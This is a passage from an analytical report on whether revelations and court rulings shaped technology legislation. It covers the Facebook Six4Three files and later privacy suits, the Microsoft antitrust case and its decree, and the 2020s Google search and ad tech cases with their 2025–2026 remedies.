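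The FTC's action against Facebook is the best candidate for a binding measure that the Six4Three files influenced. According to the government's complaint, Facebook considered in 2013 letting developers keep their access to data only if they had spent $250,000 on mobile advertising. This is clearly the episode in the email that the British committee had published seven months earlier. The complaint attributes the account to "internal Facebook documents" and does not credit the lawsuit there. The FTC had opened its investigation eight months before the committee published anything, and it had its own power to demand papers from Facebook. It could have found the email on its own, or read about it in the newspapers and then asked for it.

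The government's account is more careful than the committee's in at least one respect. The committee quoted a 2013 email in which Facebook was managing 5,200 apps with special access. The U.S. Department of Justice counted a little over two dozen developers who kept access to friends' data after April 2015, when Facebook had publicly said such access was over. The smaller number is more damaging because it concerns a promise that Facebook made to its users and broke.

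The government filed the complaint and the settlement on the same day, so no court heard the evidence. The federal judge who approved the settlement in April 2020 wrote that the allegations cast doubt on whether the laws on personal data were adequate. He could review only the settlement, and that question was for Congress.

### Congress asks for the files

On September 13, 2019, the House Judiciary Committee sent a letter requesting all the substantive filings from Six4Three's lawsuit, according to Competition Policy International's *US House Requests Facebook Files From New Startup*. The request was part of a broader inquiry into competition among technology companies, which the committee had announced on June 3, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Digital Markets Investigation* page. The files therefore did not start the inquiry.

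*Investigation of Competition in Digital Markets*, a report by the majority staff of the House Judiciary antitrust subcommittee first issued in October 2020, concluded from internal documents that Facebook tried to buy its competitors or crush them by copying their features or shutting them out. The subcommittee had by then obtained many emails directly from Facebook, so this finding did not depend on the lawsuit. Members introduced several antitrust bills in 2021, but those that would have restrained the largest platforms never became law. The FTC sued Facebook for monopolization in December 2020, citing its treatment of Vine in the complaint, and a judge ruled for Meta in November 2025.

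### The later lawsuits

Private plaintiffs and one state won very large sums from the company in the years that followed, all under laws already in place.

| Case | Law behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' class action over Cambridge Analytica | Federal privacy statutes from the 1980s and California law | $725 million settlement, agreed in December 2022 |
| Illinois users, over face recognition in photos | Illinois biometric privacy act of 2008 | $650 million settlement, approved in 2021 |
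| State of Texas, over face recognition | Texas biometric law of the 2000s | $1.4 billion settlement, July 2024 |
| Users of Flo, a period-tracking app | California's wiretapping law of 1967 | Jury verdict against Meta, August 2025 |
| Shareholders against Facebook's directors | Directors' duties under Delaware law | Settled on the second day of trial, July 2025 |

The biometric cases had the clearest effect on the company's conduct. In November 2021, some months after the Illinois settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people, though no new rule required this. Lawsuits also led Illinois legislators to revise the state's biometric privacy act in 2024, when they reduced the damages that plaintiffs could collect, as companies wanted.

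The Flo case is the only one in the table that reached a verdict. The jury found that Meta had used software Flo built into its app to record, without consent, what women entered. Lawmakers had already heard about the practice. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed Flo's data sharing in 2019, and the FTC settled with the app's maker in 2021. Washington State passed a strict law on health data in 2023, two years before the verdict, after the Supreme Court's abortion ruling made such records more dangerous to hold. The verdict established that an old wiretapping law can cover a modern tracking tool, which matters for damages and for other companies that use similar tools.

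The Delaware case came closest to putting Facebook's leaders on the stand about Cambridge Analytica. Shareholders had wanted this for years. In Feuer's *Verified Complaint* (2019), for example, a shareholder sued Zuckerberg and seven other current and former directors and officers, and said he believed discovery would further support his claims. At the trial six years later, shareholders sought to make the defendants repay the company billions of dollars, including the FTC penalty. The court heard a privacy expert and a former director on the first day. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Meta director, was due to testify on the second day, and Zuckerberg the following week. The parties settled before the second day's testimony began and did not announce the terms. The remaining witnesses did not testify, so anything they would have admitted at trial stayed out of the public record.

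### Federal privacy law, 2022 to 2026

Disclosure does not reliably lead to legislation. By 2022 there had been years of revelations about Facebook from the press, whistleblowers, regulators and the leaked court files, but Congress has not passed a general privacy law. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect, allowed some private lawsuits and overridden most state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it gave less protection than the law in her state, California, and it never reached a vote of the full House. The American Privacy Rights Act, which senior lawmakers from both parties proposed in April 2024, failed that June when the House committee canceled its vote at the last minute.

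Disputes over whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue held up federal privacy legislation each time. Internal emails can persuade a doubtful legislator that a company misbehaved, but they don't help decide whether California should keep its own rules. By 2022 hardly anyone in Congress disputed that data collection was a problem, so further disclosures could add little.

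The newest general bill, the SECURE Data Act, sides with business on both points. House Republicans wrote it, and a subcommittee held a hearing on it in June 2026. Twenty-two states have privacy laws, and the bill would preempt state laws on the subjects it covers and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Companies could collect what is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose to users. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected that few consumers read such disclosures and none can change them. The Facebook case supports her objection, because the setting that would have protected users' friends existed, but on a page that people who used no apps had no reason to open.

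*Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy compliance services, counts 49 federal privacy bills by September. None had created a general federal privacy law. Congress has made more progress on children's online safety. House negotiators announced a bipartisan agreement on an online safety package with privacy and data broker provisions (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill*, 2026). On September 1, a House subcommittee advanced a parental consent requirement in place of a proposed ban on social media for children (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026). These bills relate more to the child-safety cases against Meta than to Cambridge Analytica.

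### What the tests give

The best available comparison is among the states. Virginia passed a general privacy law in 2021, before any of the large privacy suits against Facebook had reached trial, and about twenty other states followed it and California. States with no case of their own passed much the same kind of law. All of them had heard about Cambridge Analytica, so the comparison cannot separate the scandal's effect from that of states copying one another. But it is hard to argue that a state needed a trial to pass a privacy law.

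Officials used the Six4Three files. The British committee based a chapter of its report on them, and the House Judiciary Committee requested the court filings. Neither committee could make binding rules by itself. Among binding measures, the FTC's passage about the $250,000 threshold comes closest to citing the files, but the agency's own powers explain that passage equally well.

The Six4Three disclosures rate level 1 on the outcome scale because they led to a parliamentary report and a congressional request. They would rate level 2 if the 2021 antitrust bills counted as a response to them, but that would be generous because the House inquiry had collected so much other evidence. The Cambridge Analytica scandal rates level 3 because of the California act, which passed before the Six4Three files came out. The FTC's order, a settlement that works as a rule for one company, should be noted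 alongside that rating.

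## What a court ruling says about existing law: the Microsoft case

The FTC's settlement with Facebook didn't test whether existing privacy law was adequate. A court ruling shows lawmakers whether existing law covers the conduct that worries them. If the government wins, opponents of a new statute can say that the existing one works. If the government loses because the existing statute doesn't cover the conduct, supporters of a new one can point to the gap.

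In American merger law, a government loss in court has helped produce a statute. In 1948 the Supreme Court allowed U.S. Steel to buy the assets of a smaller steel company, and in 1950 Congress made such purchases easier to block. The idea predated the ruling, and the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Introduction and Recommendations* gives part of the credit to a federal commission that President Roosevelt had proposed in 1938. But when the government loses because its lawyers failed to prove their case, the loss reveals no gap in the law for a new statute to fill.

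*United States v. Microsoft* is the leading technology case that the government won. It rested on the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolize a market. A company may legally have a monopoly under the act, but it may not gain or keep one by means other than a better product, business skill or luck.

### The hearings before the suit

By early 1998 Microsoft's operating systems ran about 85% of personal computers. Since 1995, a consent decree had limited how the company licensed Windows. In October 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of violating the decree by making computer manufacturers take its web browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. An appeals court rejected that reading of the decree in June 1998 but did not decide whether the bundling broke the Sherman Act.

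Meanwhile the Senate Judiciary Committee held hearings in November 1997 and in March and July 1998, published as *Competition, innovation, and public policy in the digital age* (1998). At the March hearing Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sat beside two of his chief rivals, Jim Barksdale of the browser company Netscape and Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems. The Seattle Times' *Gates* (1998) reports that McNealy called Gates "the most dangerous and powerful industrialist of our age" and that Gates denied having a monopoly. According to Tech Monitor, one question at the hearing was whether a software monopolist should face different rules from the rest of the industry.

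Microsoft's rivals wanted a lawsuit more than a new law. *Have the flood Gates opened?* (Deckmyn) reports that they asked the senators to urge the Justice Department to bring a broad antitrust case. In a speech reprinted in the Congressional Record (1998), the committee's chairman, Orrin Hatch, a Republican from Utah, warned that if one company came to control the internet, people would demand a new federal agency to regulate it. He preferred to enforce antitrust law now, but he also asked whether existing law could bring courts to the right answer "in a timely fashion". Slade Gorton, a Republican from Microsoft's home state of Washington, replied the same day that the complaints came from competitors and that consumers were benefiting from falling prices.

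Hatch had in effect made the coming case a test of whether the Sherman Act could restrain Microsoft. If it could, Congress would not need to regulate the industry.

### The trial

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft on May 18, 1998, alleging that it had set out to keep Netscape's browser, Navigator, and Sun's programming language, Java, from making it easier for users to leave Windows. Programs use calls to have the operating system do routine jobs, such as drawing a box on the screen, and each system has its own set of calls. Developers therefore write first for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most programs. The courts called this circle the applications barrier to entry. Navigator and Java ran on several operating systems and offered developers calls of their own. If enough programs came to rely on those calls, users could leave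 Windows without losing their software.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson heard the case without a jury. He limited each side to twelve main witnesses and took their direct testimony in writing, so most of the drama in court came during cross-examination. David Boies, the government's lead lawyer, used Microsoft's messages against its executives. Cameron Myhrvold, a vice president, admitted that the company's contracts had kept internet providers from offering the two browsers side by side because "we thought we would lose". When another executive said that Microsoft had wanted to cooperate with Sun, Boies produced a May 1997 email in which Gates described himself as "hard-core about NOT supporting" the latest version of Java.

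Gates did not testify in person. Boies had questioned him on video over three days in August and September 1998, and the government played excerpts throughout the trial. Gates said he did not remember important messages and argued over the meaning of ordinary words such as "concerned". The recording damaged his credibility, and at times the judge laughed at it.

Hatch told the Senate in *Competition in the Digital Age* (1999) that he had held no hearings on Microsoft during the trial. He did have newspaper accounts of the cross-examinations reprinted in the official record, and he called the government's case powerful. So at least one influential legislator was using the trial evidence to support enforcement. A pending case can thus delay legislation, because lawmakers have a reason to wait for the ruling.

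Judge Jackson's findings of fact, issued in November 1999, went heavily against Microsoft. In April 2000 he ruled that the company had broken the law, and on June 7 he ordered it to split in two, with Windows in one business and applications such as Office in the other.

### What the appeals court kept

A year later, all seven D.C. Circuit judges who heard the appeal joined a single unsigned opinion in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). They upheld the core of the government's case but threw out the order to break up the company.

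| Issue | Trial judge, 2000 | Appeals court, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegally maintaining the Windows monopoly | Violation | Upheld in part |
| Attempting to monopolize browsers | Violation | Reversed; the plaintiffs had not defined the market or shown that it had barriers to entry |
| Tying Internet Explorer to Windows | Automatically illegal | Sent back for a fuller weighing of benefits and harms |
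| Splitting the company | Ordered | Canceled |

On the first issue, Microsoft argued that software competition moved too fast for its market share to prove monopoly power. The court disagreed. Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible computers, and more than 80% if Apple's computers were included. The applications barrier protected that share whether or not Windows was the better product.

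The court then examined Microsoft's conduct one practice at a time. The plaintiffs first had to show that a practice harmed competition. If Microsoft offered a legitimate business reason for it, the plaintiffs had to rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighed it. Under this test, the court ruled against Microsoft's deals to make Internet Explorer the favored browser of internet providers, its threat to Intel over Intel's work on Java, and most of its restrictions on computer manufacturers. But the court allowed Microsoft to give its browser away and to design its own version of Java, even one that didn't work with Sun's.

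The court also held that the Sherman Act protects young technologies that are not yet real substitutes for the monopolist's product. Navigator and Java could not have replaced Windows in the 1990s, and the government did not have to prove that they would have done so later. This was probably the most important part of the ruling for lawmakers, because their most common fear about a dominant technology company is that it will crush small competitors early.

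The judges canceled the break-up for three reasons. Jackson had based it partly on findings of violations that they overturned on appeal, he had refused to hear evidence on the remedy, and he had given secret interviews to reporters while the case was pending. The court found no proof of actual bias, but it sent the case to a different judge.

The judges questioned whether a court can act quickly enough to provide an effective remedy, even when the government wins. More than six years had passed since the first conduct at issue, which, they wrote, "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By the time a court can rule, the products and competitors may have changed too much. Hatch (2001), in *Testimony of The Honorable Orrin Hatch*, called this the most significant lesson of the case. He also said that the ruling had confirmed the findings of his committee's hearings, and he still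 hoped that enforcement would make regulation unnecessary.

### The decree of 2002

In September 2001 the Justice Department stopped seeking to break up Microsoft and dropped the tying claim. It settled with the company two months later, and nine of the states joined the settlement. Nine others and the District of Columbia refused to sign and sought stricter terms. Microsoft offered to pay their legal fees if they signed, but none had accepted when the offer expired, according to eWeek.

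Senators of both parties questioned the settlement at a hearing that December. Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the committee, wanted an ending "where we know what the rules are going to be" (MCPmag, *Senators Criticize Microsoft Antitrust Settlement*, 2001). He was treating the settlement as a substitute for legislation. Microsoft's lawyer called it one of the toughest decrees of its kind. The Computer & Communication Industry Association (2001), which represented several of Microsoft's rivals, had argued that the company had already evaded the 1995 decree and would evade another.

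A new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved the settlement with some changes in November 2002. The decree barred Microsoft from punishing computer manufacturers that promoted rival software. It let manufacturers and users hide Internet Explorer's icon and choose other programs as defaults. Microsoft also had to disclose the Windows calls that its own browser and similar products used, and to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with Microsoft's servers. Massachusetts appealed for stronger terms and lost in 2004.

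A technical committee of three software experts monitored compliance. Its members could inspect Microsoft's source code, interview employees and hire staff, all at Microsoft's expense. This gave the government more technical knowledge of Microsoft than most regulators have of the companies they oversee. But the committee had to keep its work confidential, and the government could not use its findings as evidence in court, so government lawyers had to prove any violation with other evidence.

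The decree was due to end in 2007. Microsoft took years to write accurate instructions for the protocols it had to license, so the court extended the decree in stages until May 2011, thirteen years after the suit was filed. For almost nine of those years, Microsoft worked under rules that no other software company had to follow.

### A commission finds no need for a new statute

Congress passed no law on operating systems or software monopolies during these years. Its nearest response was a 2002 law that set up the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a temporary twelve-member body, to study whether the antitrust laws needed updating.

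The commission was at best partly a result of the case. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on June 27, 2001 (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2325*, 2001). The appeals court ruled the next day, so its ruling cannot have prompted the bill, although the trial and the break-up order might have. Sensenbrenner wanted the commission to study intellectual property, the global economy and the role of state attorneys general. Only the last is obviously linked to Microsoft, which states had sued alongside the federal government.

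The commission itself chose to study technology. It asked the public whether antitrust law took too static a view of fast-changing industries and whether courts should measure market power differently in them. A company that spends heavily on research and almost nothing on each extra copy has to charge far more than the copy costs, so a high price is weaker evidence of its market power than it would be in other industries.

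The Antitrust Modernization Commission published its final report in April 2007. The chapter on technology, *Antitrust Law and the “New Economy”*, concludes that Congress did not need to apply different rules to industries built on innovation. The commission reasoned that courts could absorb new economic ideas case by case, while any statutory definition of such industries would soon be out of date. It also advised Congress not to amend the section of the Sherman Act under which Microsoft had lost. That same month, the Department of Justice agreed that innovative industries needed no new rules.

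This would make sense if the government's victory had removed the argument for a new statute, but the citation test gives that explanation little support. The chapter's 88 notes do not cite the Microsoft ruling, and they rely mostly on economists, legal scholars and earlier Supreme Court cases. Some of the people involved did know the case well. John Warden, one of the commissioners, had been Microsoft's lead trial lawyer. The chapter quotes Judge Richard Posner, who had tried to mediate a settlement in 2000, and cites a paper co-written by Richard Schmalensee, an economist who had testified for Microsoft. The case may have shaped their views, but so may thirty years of economic scholarship favoring flexible rules, which the chapter describes at length.

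The commission said less about the problems the case had exposed. None of its 80 recommendations deals with how long monopoly cases take, although the appeals court and Hatch had both raised the subject. It proposed no change in the law on Sensenbrenner's question about the states, but it advised state enforcers to concentrate on local conduct. If the states had followed that advice in 1998, they would probably have left Microsoft to the federal government.

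### Other reasons for Congress's inaction

Congress may never have been likely to pass a new law. Hatch, Microsoft's most prominent critic in the Senate, was a conservative who opposed regulating the industry, and he said the March 1998 hearing was only for fact-finding. If hardly anyone wanted a new law, the ruling can't have reduced demand for one by much.

Microsoft also expanded its lobbying. It opened a Washington office only in 1995, with a single lobbyist. Its reported federal lobbying spending rose from about $2 million in 1997 to $3.7 million in 1998, the year of the suit, and about $6 million in 2000. By the mid-2000s it was spending around $9 million a year. Some of the increase went to unrelated issues such as taxes, software piracy and visas for skilled workers, so the totals don't show how much the company spent lobbying on the antitrust case.

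Some of the lobbying targeted the Justice Department. CNNMoney's *Hatch challenges Microsoft* (1998) reports that in June 1998 Hatch accused Microsoft of using the congressional budget process to restrain the department, which was suing it. A company fighting a lawsuit thus has reasons to build political influence that will outlast the suit. It is hard to say how much this affected legislation, because Microsoft had no serious bill to defeat.

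### The European decision of 2004

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, reached its own decision against Microsoft in March 2004 and fined the company €497 million for two abuses of its dominant position. The fine was then the Commission's largest on a single company. Microsoft had withheld technical information that rival makers of office servers (the machines that manage shared files, printers and user accounts) needed to make their products work properly with Windows. It had also tied Windows Media Player, its audio and video player, to Windows. The Commission ordered Microsoft to share the information and to offer a version of Windows without the player.

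The Commission collected its own evidence from customers and competitors, and its decision did not depend on the American record. Sun had complained about the server information in December 1998, during the American trial, and the Commission added the media player through its own inquiry. Neither subject was central to the American case. The Commission described the American proceedings and cited some of their findings, mainly as background on the operating system market.

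The two governments also disagreed on the remedy. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division publicly criticized the European order on the media player, which went further than anything in the American decree. The European order on servers also went further, because it covered communication among the servers themselves. A European court upheld the main parts of the decision in 2007.

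Like the United States, Europe had a general competition law, and its authorities won their case against Microsoft. No new statute on software followed there in the 2000s either. That fits the idea that a government victory reduces the demand for new rules. But both places were also optimistic about the technology industry at the time, which could explain the lack of legislation.

### Whether the case made room for Google

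The largest claim about the case, made by the law professor Tim Wu and others, is that without the suit Microsoft would have crushed Google as it had crushed Netscape. Nearly everyone who used Google in its early years reached it through Windows, and by 2002 more than 90% of them probably did so through Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have steered those users to its own search engine.

The decree protected Google's access to users in two episodes. In 2006 Google paid Dell to install its search software on new computers, and the decree barred Microsoft from retaliating against manufacturers that made such deals. Google also complained that the search function built into Windows Vista put its own desktop search program at a disadvantage, and in 2007 Microsoft agreed to let users and manufacturers choose a different default. Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him and that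 without it most people would be using a Microsoft phone system instead of Google's Android. He had an obvious interest in blaming the government for a business failure, but his statement also supports the view that the case restrained the company.

The evidence on the other side is mostly about timing. Google was supplying search results to Yahoo by 2000 and to AOL by 2002, before the decree took effect. Its search engine was a website that worked in any browser, so it depended on Windows much less than Netscape's software had. Microsoft bought its search results from other companies until it launched its own engine in 2005, which suggests it overlooked the business at first. Netscape, the company the suit was meant to help, had already lost the browser market.

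The case could have affected Microsoft's behavior before the decree, since the company was on trial or negotiating from 1998 onward and its managers had reason to be careful. The 2001 ruling also made it easier for competitors to sue. Microsoft paid $750 million in 2003 to settle claims over Netscape, by then part of AOL Time Warner, and close to $2 billion the next year to settle with Sun. The evidence supports the claim that the decree protected Google's distribution in 2006 and 2007, but whether Google would have failed without the case is a guess.

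Even if the larger claim is true, it describes the effect of an 1890 statute on one company. Apple could still do things with its operating system that the decree barred Microsoft from doing. The ruling had a wider effect as precedent, which the Justice Department relied on when it sued Google over search in 2020. That October, Sensenbrenner was still arguing against a wholesale rewrite of the antitrust laws in his *Statement on the House Antitrust, Commercial and Administrative Law Majority Staff Report* (2020).

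The Microsoft case is at level 1 on the outcome scale because of the Senate's 2001 hearing on the settlement and, more doubtfully, the commission. The commission does not justify level 3, even though Congress created it by statute, because the statute only ordered a study and put no obligation on any company. The decree should be listed beside the level as a rule that bound one company until 2011. The case would also have a low level if it had worked as Hatch hoped, because he wanted enforcement to make new regulation unnecessary.

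## Court findings used by regulators abroad: the Google cases

The European Commission gathered its own evidence against Microsoft and used the American record mostly as background. The two American cases against Google are a better test of whether regulators can use another country's court findings, because Europe, Britain and Japan were all writing rules for large platforms during the cases. The sequence and citation tests can show whether the findings shaped those rules.

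### The search case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on October 20, 2020, and a second group of states, led by Colorado, sued that December. Both suits concerned contracts under which Google paid Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies such as Mozilla to make it the default search engine. The plaintiffs said Google was using these contracts to keep a monopoly, in violation of the same section of the Sherman Act that Microsoft had broken.

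Judge Amit Mehta heard the case without a jury from September to November 2023 and ruled against Google on August 5, 2024. Google had handled about 90% of American searches in 2020, and almost 95% of those on phones. Roughly half of all searches went through the browsers and devices that the contracts covered. A search engine improves by recording what people type and which results they click, so the contracts kept rivals from getting the data they needed to catch up. Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine but found that it had also protected its lead illegally. He used the D.C. Circuit's 2001 Microsoft ruling as his guide.

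### What Google paid

The government's complaint could only estimate that Google paid Apple between $8 billion and $12 billion a year. The trial produced the real numbers.

- Google paid $26.3 billion for default positions worldwide in 2021, roughly four times its other costs for search combined.
- Apple received 36% of Google's revenue from searches in Safari, Apple's browser. An economist testifying for Google let this slip in open court, and Google's chief executive confirmed it the next day at a different trial.
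- Apple's share came to about $20 billion in 2022.
- Google estimated in 2020 that losing the default on Apple devices would cost it 60% to 80% of its searches there, and around $30 billion in net revenue.

Google's estimate that it would lose most of its iPhone searches if it lost the default was probably the figure most useful to the plaintiffs. Google had long argued that people chose it because it was better and could switch in a few taps. If Google had fully believed this, it would not have expected such a large loss. Another internal study from 2020 found that Google could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue, which is close to a textbook description of monopoly power.

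Regulators already knew some of this. In its July 2020 study of online advertising, Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, reported that Google paid about £1.2 billion for default positions in the UK in 2019, most of it to Apple. The CMA got that figure using its own legal powers, three years before the American trial.

### Closed sessions and sealed exhibits

The public nearly missed much of this evidence. Before the trial, Mehta said he did not know the industry as well as the companies did and took their warnings about competitive harm seriously. He often closed the courtroom in the first weeks, and he heard most of the testimony of John Giannandrea, an Apple executive who had once run Google's search division, in private. Apple, Microsoft and other companies that were not parties to the case had also asked for secrecy because the evidence included their contracts and plans.

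The Justice Department had been posting exhibits on its website after using them in court, but took them down when Google objected in the second week. In one disputed exhibit, a set of notes, a Google finance executive called search advertising "one of the world's greatest business models ever created" and compared it to selling cigarettes or drugs. He testified that he had written the notes for a course on public speaking and had been exaggerating. Mehta released the notes. *The New York Times* asked the court for more access that October, and the proceedings became more open as the trial went on. The $26.3 billion figure came out late that month, after Mehta overruled Google's objection that disclosing it would weaken the company in future negotiations.

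A regulator abroad could read the main figures by the end of 2023 and the court's long published opinion in August 2024. It could not read the closed testimony or the blacked-out parts of the exhibits without help from Google, the court or the Justice Department.

### The deleted chats

Some evidence no longer existed because Google's internal chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant documents, but Google let individual employees decide which chats were relevant. It began saving chats automatically only in February 2023, more than two years after the government sued. Google also taught employees to copy lawyers on sensitive emails, which made it easier to claim legal privilege.

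Three federal judges dealt with the chats in different ways. In the game maker Epic's suit over Google's app store, Judge James Donato let the jury assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company in December 2023. Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he imposed no penalty because the one the plaintiffs wanted would not have changed his view of whether Google had broken the law. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the advertising case, also thought Google's conduct might deserve sanctions but found that she did not need them to decide the case.

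In January 2024, ten weeks after testimony in the search trial ended, the Justice Department and the FTC rewrote their standard letters to companies under antitrust investigation to specify that the duty to preserve documents covers disappearing messages. The chats probably prompted this change. The duty already existed, but the new letters go to every company the agencies investigate.

### The search remedy

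The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, its browser, and stop paying for default positions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on September 2, rejected both requests. Mehta reasoned that Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal restraints, and that ending the payments would do serious, sometimes "crippling", harm to the companies that received them. The trial evidence on the size of the payments helped Google here, because larger payments meant that Apple and Mozilla would lose more from a ban.

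Generative AI also changed the case. No witness at the 2023 trial called chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but they were a central subject of the 2025 remedies hearing. Mehta wrote that the remedy required him to predict the future, which he said judges are not especially good at.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, allows Google to keep paying for default positions, but each agreement must end within a year and cannot stop the other company from promoting a rival search engine or AI product. Google cannot require phone makers to install its search, browser or AI apps in order to get its app store. It must give approved competitors some of its search data at marginal cost, including the records of user behavior that it uses to build two of its ranking models. It must also supply competitors with its search results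 for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use these results for at most 40% of its American queries, and the limit then falls to encourage competitors to build their own search engines.

The judgment lasts six years, and its enforcement provisions follow those of the Microsoft decree, though its technical committee has five experts instead of three. The committee may share what it learns only with Google, the plaintiffs and the court, so a foreign regulator that wants to know how well the remedy is working will have to find out for itself.

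Both sides appealed. Google filed in January 2026 and asked the court to put the ruling on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and the states followed in February. They want the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but overturn the decision letting it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google argues that "competition on the merits" is never illegal, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. They are still arguing in the trial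 court over the details of the remedy, where Google complains that the enforcers are asking for more than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### The advertising technology case

The second case concerns the software that fills advertising space on websites. When a page loads, a program called a publisher ad server offers the space for sale, an exchange auctions it in a fraction of a second, and other programs bid on behalf of advertisers. Google owns the leading product at each stage. DFP is its ad server, AdX its exchange and AdWords its main tool for advertisers.

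The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google on January 24, 2023, Judge Brinkema held a trial without a jury in September 2024, and she ruled on April 17, 2025, according to the department's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment*. She found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers, where it had a 91% share, and for ad exchanges, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. She also found that Google had illegally tied the two together, since a website that wanted live bids from AdX, Google's exchange, had to use DFP, its ad server. Google had made the tie more valuable with a series of auction policies, including Last Look, which let AdX see the best rival bid before making its own.

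The government lost on two points. Brinkema found too little evidence of a monopoly in a third market, for advertisers' networks. She also ruled that Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld were not anticompetitive in themselves. According to NewsNation's *Google's digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly*, that finding would probably help Google resist a forced sale.

On September 2, 2026, exactly a year after Mehta's decision, Brinkema refused to order a sale. Her first order was two pages long. The full opinion stayed under seal for 14 days so that the parties could propose redactions, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). It showed that she considered selling AdX and DFP too complex and disruptive, and that the government had no committed buyer. Montoya (2026) notes in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's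 Ad Tech* that Brinkema also treated AI as a possible threat to the stability of website advertising.

Google must instead connect DFP and AdX to Prebid, an open-source bidding system that competes with its own, and send AdX's live bids to other companies' ad servers. AdWords may no longer steer bids toward Google's own exchange. These rules will last six years, not the fifteen the plaintiffs requested. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling a significant victory and said Google had offered new concessions while its executives were on the witness stand. Montoya more accurately describes most of the changes as uncontroversial, because Google had proposed or accepted many of them. Still, the department's claim has some merit, since the trial may have partly prompted the concessions Google offered during it.

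Google has appealed this ruling too. Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and a class of website publishers are suing Google for damages in New York and relying on the government's win, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. American law makes that fairly easy, because private plaintiffs can use a final judgment won by the government as evidence against the same defendant. Regulators in other countries have no such rule to rely on.

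### Congress had already tried

The main American bills on large platforms failed before either trial began. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. Two weeks later the committee voted 20 to 2 for the Open App Markets Act, which would have made Apple and Google allow other app stores and payment systems on their phones. Industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against the bills, and some Democrats worried that the first bill would make it harder to remove harmful posts. Senate leaders never scheduled a floor vote on either. Both bills expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023, eight months before the search trial opened.

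Bills since then have mostly reused older text. The sponsors of the first act reintroduced it in June 2023, again before the trial. Sponsors reintroduced the Open App Markets Act in June 2025, after the liability rulings in both cases, but neither ruling was about app stores. The bill closest in subject to the advertising case would make the largest advertising companies give up all but one part of the chain between website and advertiser. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, first introduced it in May 2022, eight months before the Justice Department sued. All three fail the sequence test, and none has become law. The Senate's antitrust subcommittee did hold a hearing in April 2025 on remedies in the big technology cases.

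As with Microsoft, the government's victories gave opponents of a new statute an argument that the old one works. Supporters can reply that the remedies show what a court will not do under the Sherman Act. Mehta declined to let websites limit how Google uses their content, partly because he considered the request "overly regulatory", and he refused to stop Google from favoring its own services. The agencies have now lost all three of their recent attempts to break up a major technology company, including the FTC's case against Meta, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Congress has not taken up the supporters' argument so far.

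### How evidence crosses a border

The European Commission may rely on any relevant evidence it obtained lawfully, including public records from foreign courts, but a foreign court's findings do not bind it. The Commission has to prove a violation of European law in European markets, and the company has a right to contest each fact. A finding that Google controls 90% of American searches, for example, does not prove anything about searches in France. Mehta's findings are most useful to regulators abroad where they concern the whole company, such as those on Google's internal estimate of what being the default search engine is worth.

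Sealed evidence is much harder to get. American antitrust agencies generally can't give a foreign agency a company's confidential documents unless the company agrees. A 1994 statute allows exceptions under special agreements, but for decades the only such agreement was with Australia. Companies often agree when they want several countries to approve a merger quickly, but they have less reason to when defending against a monopoly charge.

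American courts can also order a person or company to hand over evidence for use in a foreign proceeding. The leading case is *Intel v. AMD*. AMD, a chip maker, had complained to the European Commission about its rival Intel and wanted the Commission to see documents that Intel had produced in an unrelated American lawsuit. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that judges could order this but were free to refuse. The Commission had told the Court that it did not want the documents, because it had its own powers of investigation and did not want complainants using American discovery to get around its confidentiality rules. The trial judge then refused AMD's request.

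Court records therefore seem to matter less to a regulator that can demand the files itself than to a legislator or a newspaper.

### Three laws and their dates

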